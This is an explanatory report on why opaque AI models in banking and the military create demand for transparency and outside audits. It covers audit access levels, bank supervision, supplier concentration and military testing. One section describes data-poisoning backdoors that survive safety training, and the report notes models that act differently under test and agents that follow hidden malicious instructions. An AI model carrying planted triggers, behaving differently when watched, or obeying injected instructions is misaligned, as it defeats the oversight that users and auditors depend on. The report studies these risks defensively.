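# Requiring AI systems to be transparent and auditable when the economy and defence depend on them

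## Why AI behaviour is hard to explain, and what an audit is

In an AI audit, someone other than the company that built a model checks the model or the company against stated claims or standards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside examiners already check company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains more rigorously than anyone checks AI.

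Banks, government agencies and armed forces have begun to rely on general-purpose AI models, which can summarise documents, write software and operate other programs. Few of them build their own models, so they depend on a developer, the company that trains the model. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Calls to make developers undergo audits and publish information about their models arise because nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a model produces one answer and not another.

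### Training instead of programming

An ordinary loan calculator has no such difficulty. For a loan of $200,000 at 6% a year over 30 years, it takes the monthly interest rate (0.005) and the number of payments (360) and works out

monthly payment = 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ (1 − 1.005^−360) = $1,199.10.

Suppose the screen shows $1,193.25 instead. An examiner can read through the program until she finds the line where somebody typed 365 rather than 360. Once a programmer fixes that line, the program calculates every later loan of this kind correctly.

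Now suppose the bank gives a language model an applicant's file, sixty pages of payslips, statements and letters, and asks for a one-page summary. The summary leaves out a missed payment. The examiner has no rule to read that would explain the omission, because no programmer wrote one about missed payments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how such a model is built. The model is a network of simple processing nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by the strengths of its connections, called weights, and passes on a result. In the main stage of training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the network, and the model predicts how each passage continues. When it predicts badly, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced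 the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that turn out to be correct, and penalises others.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The program code only specifies how to multiply these numbers and in what order. It would be much the same for a model without the fault, so nobody can repair the fault by correcting a line of code. The developer can train the model further on better examples, but must then test it again to see what else has changed.

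If asked why it left the payment out, the model will give a fluent answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, considers this more troublesome than no answer, because it gives an illusion of explanation. An officer who reads a model's risk summary cannot tell whether the justification beside it reflects the actual basis of the assessment or is a plausible account written afterwards. The same doubt applies to the chain of thought, the text that many newer models write while they work towards an answer.

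Could better research close the gap altogether? Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, offer a mathematical proof that it could not. They call an explanation completely faithful if a reader could compute from it, for any input, how likely the model is to give each possible output. A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, meet that standard, at a length no person could read. Suzuki and Wang show that, leaving aside comparatively small terms,

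average prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ average complexity of the task.

The error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the output from the input, and for ordinary language it is very large. A good model keeps its error small, so the explanation has to be long, and past a certain length no human can understand it. The proof rules out a short and complete account of everything a model does, but not a short and accurate account of why the model dropped one missed payment. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for a given use, and designing rules on the assumption that explanations will stay incomplete.

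An AI system can be opaque to everyone because it is complex, or opaque only to those without access because a company owns it and keeps it secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is secret, but its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. A frontier model is usually both secret and complex. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of corporate AI risk disclosures, quotes large companies that use AI complaining of each problem. Citigroup objected that most developers do not disclose their training data, which forces users to trust them blindly. Mastercard warned that nobody can "walk back" the logic by which an inscrutable model reached a decision. Disclosure would address Citigroup's complaint, but it would not solve the problem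 Mastercard describes.

### What an outsider can ask

An outsider who learns that the model left a missed payment out of its summary of a loan file may ask three kinds of question, and a good answer to one can leave the others open. The first is what the developer did, including what data it used, which tests it ran before release, and whether it had seen this fault and released the model anyway. The second is what the model does, such as how often it omits a missed payment across a thousand loan files and whether it does so more for some applicants than for others. The third is why the model omitted the payment, meaning what happened inside the network as it turned the file into a summary.

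Transparency means making information about a model or its developer available to the public, a regulator or an auditor. It mainly gives them the developer's own account of what the developer did. A developer may also publish test results, which bear on what the model does, but readers then have to trust that it chose fair tests and reported the bad results along with the good. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication is not enough, since many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. Their point about confidentiality still holds, because a full public description of a model's defences would help anyone who wanted to get past them.

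An audit replaces the developer's judgement with somebody else's. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of computation a developer says it used. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Their definition of a frontier AI audit is stricter than the general one because it also requires deep and secure access to information that the developer does not publish. An audit can establish what the developer did and what the model does, but it may not show why the model does it, just as a car can fail a crash test before an engineer has found the weak joint.

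Interpretability research explains why a model behaves as it does by studying the computations inside it. Its methods are young, and an auditor may not be able to use them.

A system is auditable if an outsider can establish what it did and, as far as possible, why. A bank that keeps the applicant's file, the exact instruction, the model version and the summary has a fairly auditable process, even though the model remains opaque. Without those records, an auditor could not reliably reconstruct the event by running the file again, because models can give inconsistent outputs to identical inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

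### How much an auditor gets to see

Two audits of the same model can deserve very different degrees of trust, depending on what the developer let the auditor examine. The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds its own term for information outside the model. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the loan summaries.

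| Access | What the auditor has | What she could do about the loan summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit thousands of invented files and count the omissions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words | See how close the model came to mentioning the payment |
| White-box | The weights and all the internal numbers, with the ability to train the model further | Look for the computations behind the omission, and for faults that ordinary requests do not bring out |
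| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Find out whether the training data contained such files and whether the developer knew of the fault |

An auditor can have white-box access and still know nothing about the training data. Definitions of white-box access vary, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and the training procedure, though typically not the data.

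That paper argues that black-box testing is the least an auditor should accept. Such testing gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works whatever the system's inner design, and shows how the system really behaves, which no document can guarantee. Casper and colleagues agree that these tests are useful but describe their limits. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor must guess which ones matter. The auditor also cannot study the model apart from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, a difficulty that ordinary software does not present.

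The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since one sets a minimum level of access and the other argues for more than the minimum. Industry has not always accepted even that minimum. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

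### Amodei's argument and his change of position

The difficulty of explaining AI behaviour was largely a specialist's concern until April 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that linked the problem to the economy and defence. The essay begins by contrasting programming with training. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". When a model summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually right.

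The essay argues that developers who cannot see how a model works cannot rule out harmful behaviour they never intended, and that they find ways around its safeguards only by chance. The same opacity makes it hard for anyone, sceptics included, to show how dangerous a model is or is not. It is also a legal obstacle to some uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain. Amodei thought that interpretability might become a reliable way to diagnose faults within five to ten years, but that enormously capable systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected these systems to be central to the economy, technology and national security and to act with great autonomy, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

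The weak point in Amodei's argument is the step from not understanding AI systems to concluding that they are dangerous. People rely on many things they do not understand in detail, including economies and human brains, which Amodei mentions in his footnotes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports a philosophical view that one can establish that a system is reliable without understanding its inner workings. A bank that had checked ten thousand summaries against the files might reasonably take that view. Amodei replies that good behaviour under test is poor evidence that a system has no tendency to mislead, and he compares such testing to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. How much explanation a user needs therefore depends on whether the fault to guard against is an accidental error or a concealed one.

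Amodei argued in the essay that developers should have to disclose their safety and security practices, including any use of interpretability in testing before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly. Although he was alarmed, he did not go as far as asking for a law that would compel developers to look inside their models. He wrote that the practice was too immature and that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

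Fourteen months later he no longer thought disclosure was sufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June 2026, he listed transparency legislation among measures that "are not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". He said a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so it made sense to collect evidence first. Anthropic had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to attack computer systems he described as a risk to the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He now wanted qualified third parties to test frontier models, which would have to pass as aircraft must, and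 he wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a draft bill to that effect.

The change is real but narrower than it may appear. These mandatory tests measure what a model does, and his proposed requirements include no duty to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. The later essay therefore doesn't answer his 2025 objection that nobody could say what such a duty should contain. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that by 30 November 2026 he was also asking for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on a developer's premises with roughly the access of an employee. Stanton also reported that he was telling readers that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

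Amodei has money at stake. In his 2025 essay, he says that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explained decisions. A law that rewarded explanation would favour a company that had invested in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy draws accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes rules to suit itself. But binding tests would also take up Anthropic's time and reduce its sales, so his financial interest does not entirely favour regulation.

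*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on techtrenches.dev, points out that his November essay came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. In the essay, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January to improve security. The commentator believes the company did postpone something, because it had told investors in its prospectus about a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts.

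## How economic reliance on AI creates demand for audits

A bank can use a language model for some time before depending on it. When the model first starts summarising loan files, loan officers still read every file and catch any missed payment that a summary leaves out. Because the summaries are usually right, the officers gradually read fewer files, and the bank gives each of them more applicants. New recruits learn the job from summaries and get little practice reading the full sixty-page files. After a few years, the bank cannot quickly return to having officers read every file, and few of its staff would notice an error in a summary.

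This sequence is not inevitable, since a bank can keep checking a sample of files by hand. But these checks cost money every month, while the fault they guard against may not appear for years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, touched on the problem in a framework it gave its examiners in November 2026. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), one consideration is whether the staff who oversee an AI system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer who has to approve forty summaries in a morning may have the authority to intervene but little of the information or practical ability needed to do so.

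Figures on the extent of this reliance are patchy. In *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the firms that replied already used AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported in October 2026 that banks had since begun competing to adopt agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

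International figures are even scarcer. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions, told the G20 in October 2025 that dependence on suppliers was particularly hard to monitor. It gave limited data and a lack of transparency among the reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) does report that global technology companies had come to control more parts of the AI supply chain, although competition in hardware had grown.

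### When many firms share one model

Concentration matters because firms that rely on the same model can fail together. Suppose a hundred firms each have a 1% chance in any month that their model fails badly enough to stop their work. If every firm has its own model and the failures are independent, all hundred will almost never stop in the same month. If they all use the same model, and a flaw in it stops all of them, there is a 1% chance of that happening each month.

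| In any one month | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more firms fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred fail | 10^−200 | 1% |

The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 whether the models are independent or shared. The probability that all 100 independent models fail together is 0.01^100, or 10^−200, because each has to fail separately. With a shared model, a single failure is enough, so the probability is 0.01.

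If banks use independent models, a model fails somewhere in most months, but the affected bank's customers can go elsewhere. If all the banks share one model, most months pass without any failure, which may persuade everybody that the arrangement is safe, but on average once in a hundred months every bank stops working at the same time.

Real firms fall between these extremes. Two banks that use the same model may give it different instructions and filter its answers differently, so a flaw may hurt only one of them. Two models from rival developers can also have the same flaw if the developers trained them on similar text. Sharing a model also helps, because a developer that finds a flaw can repair it for every customer at once, and a single good audit can protect all hundred firms.

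### Why buyers may not get transparency by contract

A bank that wants to know more about a model could ask for that information in its contract with the supplier. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, suggests that buyers seek terms on audit rights, notice of material changes, incident reports and liability, but the supplier has to agree to them.

Buyers know less than developers about how carefully an AI model was tested, a problem economists call asymmetric information. A bank can compare the price and speed of two models in an afternoon, but a flaw that appears once in a hundred months will not show up in a trial. If banks cannot tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, they will not pay extra for the care, and the careful developer cannot recover the cost of its testing. That developer can hire an auditor and advertise the result, so the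 market may produce some audits without any law. Buyers can rely on those audits only to the extent that the auditor is independent and has adequate access to the model.

Banks may also lack the bargaining power to demand audits. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports US regulators' complaint that core service providers, which run basic account software for many banks, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks on suppliers. Developers of frontier models may have more bargaining power than these providers. According to Khaleej Times, European banks and supervisors were frustrated in 2026 by their limited access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A bank that is still asking for access to a model is in a weak position to demand an audit of it.

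A bank may have no contract with the developer of an AI model it relies on, because it buys loan software from a company that built another firm's model into it. On 11 September 2026, four US agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers to replace their 2023 guidance. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* explains that a supplier's use of subcontractors would create no presumption that the bank should oversee them directly. The bank would look to the supplier's own checks instead. This spares banks from investigating long chains of companies, but the firm that relies on the model may then never question its developer. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* adds that banks could accept some remaining risk where alternatives are limited, as they often are for a small buyer dealing with a large supplier.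 The agencies are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Even a well-informed bank with a strong negotiator would probably buy too little auditing, because other people bear part of the loss. In the table above, each bank's own chance of failure is 1% in both columns, so a bank gains nothing by avoiding the supplier its competitors use. But sharing a supplier makes a general stoppage more likely, and the merchants who would go unpaid during one take no part in the negotiation.

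The cost of an audit creates a similar problem. Suppose a thorough audit of the shared model costs $2 million and would save each of the hundred banks $100,000 in expected losses. Together the banks would save $10 million, but no single bank would spend $2 million to save $100,000. They could split the bill through a consortium, as the proposed guidance discusses, but each bank would still be tempted to let the others pay, and the developer would still have to give the auditor access. A government could make audits compulsory, but that might not work better, since it could require too much checking or the wrong kind.

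### How banks validate models

Bank supervisors were dealing with a version of this problem long before language models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, the name of the Federal Reserve's version. It was not a statute, but examiners could criticise a bank that fell short, so banks treated it as close to a duty. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from competent people who had not built the model and had enough standing to get it changed.

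The central task is validation. A conventional credit-scoring model, for example, uses an applicant's income, debts and late payments to estimate the probability of default. Validators first examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether the data suit the purpose and whether there is a good reason for each factor to affect the score as it does. They then compare its predictions with results. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should have defaulted, and 80 defaults would mean something was wrong. Finally, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case new applicants no longer resemble the people in the original data.

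A language model that summarises loan files fits this procedure badly. The validators cannot give a reason for each of its billions of weights. No later event will show whether a summary was right, as a default does for a credit score, so the bank has to decide which omissions are serious and pay people to look for them. The model may also summarise the same file differently from one day to the next. If the supplier updates the model after the bank has validated it, the validation describes a model the bank no longer uses. Steptoe reports that the OCC recognised in its November framework that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for such systems.

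On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the changes. The new guidance keeps the checks on conceptual soundness and outcomes, and covers models bought from suppliers. But the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. They also excluded generative AI, including language models, and AI agents because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

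Relaxing the old approach made some sense, because validating a harmless tool on a fixed timetable can waste effort. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) considered the 2011 guidance an effective foundation, even for AI, but argued that clarifying it would remove obstacles to adoption. Excluding language models altogether did not clarify it, though. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that regulators left bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also wanted the agencies to assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

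In April the agencies promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) had listed no such request by 13 November. The OCC did issue its examiners' framework on 4 November, titled *Super Intelligence*, the term federal agencies now use for AI because of an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the framework, some of the established principles for managing model risk "may be instructive", but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of a failure, the variability of a model's outputs and their reliance on suppliers who keep updating the model.

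The framework sorts AI uses by what could go wrong and how freely the system acts, so a simple program that can move money may rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. It imposes no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A national bank therefore knows what an examiner may ask about its language model, but not how much validation would be enough. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

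### Reasons for refusing credit

Validation concerns how a model performs across many cases, but US lending law also entitles each refused applicant to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not just say that she failed its internal standards or scored too low.

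A lender using a conventional scoring model can calculate and list the factors that most lowered an applicant's score, but a language model's stated reasons for a refusal may have nothing to do with why the applicant was refused. Even if the model is right about 99 applicants in 100, the lender might still be unable to say truthfully why it turned down a particular one.

The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that one risk factor in the OCC's framework is whether a bank can trace an AI output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. The framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers, and underwriting in which AI only assists in the second.

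A lender can reduce the difficulty by having the language model summarise the file while a loan officer or a simple scoring model decides. The reasons in the letter are then the real ones, but they may rest on a false summary. An applicant who reads in the letter about a missed payment the model invented can object, but nobody complains when the model leaves out a real one and the applicant gets the loan. The duty to give reasons therefore leads applicants to check only for errors that hurt them. It also creates less demand for audits of frontier models than it might seem to, because a lender can comply by not using those models to make the decision.

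### What financial supervisors did in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's staff, told a seminar in Helsinki that AI adoption was not yet transformational and that existing frameworks addressed many of the weaknesses, though authorities needed better data. By then the FSB had published a case study of financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers, which examined how essential and concentrated the suppliers were and how easily a firm could replace one.

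Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that by June US examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. The examiners wanted to know whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards, whether the bank could leave a supplier after a safety breach, and who had the authority to shut a system down. They were applying existing rules, including those on model risk, while they gathered information.

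Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers at the end of August. He warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). He asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at once (The Record, *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*). He also called for authorities to support the safe release of models, and for financial institutions to be able to recover from an attack (FSB, 2026).

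European supervisors concentrated on recovery too. In July the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against cyberattacks that use AI. Khaleej Times, again citing unnamed people, reports that supervisors also asked euro-zone banks to map the AI that they and their suppliers use and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, in which a bank keeps a separate system to take over if its main one is compromised. They preferred to work with the industry instead of adding requirements. In the United States, questions were now about AI agents, including whether a bank could track and audit their decisions.

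Mythos increased the fear that attackers would use AI against banks. This danger differs from a flaw in a model that the banks themselves use, and auditing a bank's own supplier would do little against a criminal with another developer's model. Bailey's warning about concentration applies to both dangers, because an attacker could find a weakness in a supplier that many banks share. For either danger, supervisors have mostly asked whether banks can control their systems and recover, and have put less weight on explaining why a model behaves as it does.

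### Managing dependence without understanding the model

Some critics think that priority is right. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warned against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internal workings. Many effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, work without examining those internals. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Arvind Narayanan, favours policies of resilience, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

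A bank with a backup data centre does not need to know whether a fire, a flood or a cut cable will close the first one. Similarly, a bank that can work without its AI supplier is protected against flaws in the model, including any that an auditor misses. It is also protected against the supplier's bankruptcy or a government order, which no audit of the model would reveal.

The benefit of redundancy depends on its form. If the hundred firms in the earlier illustration were split equally between two independent suppliers, the chance of all failing together would drop from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of at least half failing would nearly double, to 1.99%, because either supplier could now cause it. Giving every firm a backup model works better. If the two models fail independently, a firm loses both in only 0.01% of months. If one failure in ten comes from a fault that both models share, however,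 that figure rises to about 0.11%. A bank cannot tell which figure is more accurate without knowing something about how the developers made the models.

Somebody also has to notice a failure before switching to a backup. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a model that leaves missed payments out of its summaries keeps running, and the bank may learn of the fault only when the loans go bad. Running two models on the same files would expose some of these errors, because the summaries would disagree, but it would not expose errors that both models make.

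Being able to switch suppliers protects a bank and gives it some bargaining power, because a supplier that fears losing customers has more reason to answer their questions. Switching takes time, though, since the bank has to test the new model on its own files and rewrite its instructions. If a hundred banks leave the same supplier in the same week, its competitors may not have the computing capacity to serve them. British supervisors encourage separate recovery systems, which avoid this bottleneck but are expensive to build and maintain.

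Liability makes somebody pay for the harm. It can cover outsiders' losses, which a contract between a bank and its supplier is unlikely to do, and it leaves companies free to find the cheapest way of preventing them. Under the proposed US guidance, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank facing such claims has a reason to want an audit, or an indemnity from the supplier.

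A lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the loss exceeds what the defendant can pay, as it might after a failure at a hundred banks. Insurance does not reliably cover the difference. According to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a small base, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover. A claimant must also show what caused the loss. That requires knowing what the model received and produced, and may require access to the model itself, which the developer controls.

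## How military reliance on AI creates demand for audits

Suppose an army headquarters uses a language model to summarise several hundred patrol reports and drone observations about a town, and an officer reads the summary before deciding whether to attack a building. The summary leaves out a report that three families moved into the building on Tuesday. The fault resembles the missed payment in the loan file, but the army cannot undo an attack, and its opponent has a strong reason to cause such faults.

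A military that uses AI faces most of the problems a bank has with opaque models and powerful suppliers. It also needs to know whether the model will behave in combat as it did in tests, whether an adversary has planted behaviour in it, whether the supplier can change or withdraw it during an operation, and who is legally responsible for its errors.

The US armed forces have many AI systems to audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports 378 military uses of AI as of February. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it. The Pentagon replied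 that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Testing a missile and testing a model

An army that buys missiles can test a sample and infer how the rest will perform, because the factory builds them all to one design. If the design changes, engineers can list the parts that differ and test those. They also know enough physics to predict how the missile will fly in conditions they haven't tested.

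An army can test a language model far more times than it can test a missile. Suppose the headquarters wants to be 95% confident that its model omits a vital report less than once in 1,000 summaries. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of n correct summaries in a row would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at about n = 3,000. A model can write 3,000 summaries in a day, but people would need 1,000 hours to check them at 20 minutes each.

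The result applies only to that version of the model and to files like those in the test. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the headquarters must either spend the 1,000 hours four times a year or rely on an old result. It cannot test only the parts that changed, as it could with a missile, because further training may shift billions of weights slightly. Combat also differs from the test because the enemy may jam the drones so that reports arrive incomplete, or feed false reports into the stream.

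### Behaviour planted by an adversary

Testers who run three thousand trials can find a fault that occurs at random, but they will probably miss a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000^3, or 125 trillion, possible combinations, and testing them all at a million a day would take about 340,000 years.

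An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through data poisoning, which means getting doctored text into the model's training data. Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with different numbers of poisoned documents in the data. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish.

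A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents instead of a fixed share of the training data.

The study does not show that anyone has poisoned a model in military use. Frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than leaving out reports about civilians. The attacker must also get the documents past any filters the developer uses. Later training might remove the backdoor, but standard safety training failed to remove the ones that Hubinger and colleagues planted in their own models (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). An auditor looking for planted behaviour therefore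 needs to know where the training data came from, and would benefit from examining the model's internals.

### Chinese models on government devices

Fear of planted behaviour is strongest when the developer is in a rival country. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

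The US government wants American models to win customers abroad, so it has a stake in how DeepSeek's models are judged. Its figures measure how easily an outsider can misdirect those models, not whether DeepSeek or the Chinese state planted anything in them.

Congress has nevertheless moved towards bans. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill that two House members introduced on 1 October 2026, would go further. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from all government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill is in committee. An agency could obey such a law only if it knew which model its software contained, and a supplier that had adapted and renamed a Chinese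 model might not disclose it.

Open weights also complicate the case for a ban. An army that downloads a model can examine its weights, keep one version for years and use it after the developer has gone bankrupt or turned hostile. If it instead uses an American model on the developer's servers, it is presumably less worried about sabotage by the developer, but it usually has none of these advantages, and the developer can change or withdraw the model.

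### What American rules demand

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Testers must use realistic conditions and repeat software tests after changes to confirm that safety features still work. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, an approval flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on development.

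The headquarters' summarising model would probably fall outside the directive, because it is not a weapon and an officer decides whether to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software used to find and strike a target as a weapon system. That would subject more language models to the directive's approvals and tests.

Outsiders know little about how officials apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to name the weapons it had reviewed, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as still sharing little information.

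The directive is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

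In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five broader principles that apply to all military AI, one of which is that it should be "traceable". The relevant staff should understand how a system was made and how it operates, and others should be able to check its methods, data and design records. With a frontier model, the Pentagon may be unable to meet the data requirement, because the developer keeps its training data secret.

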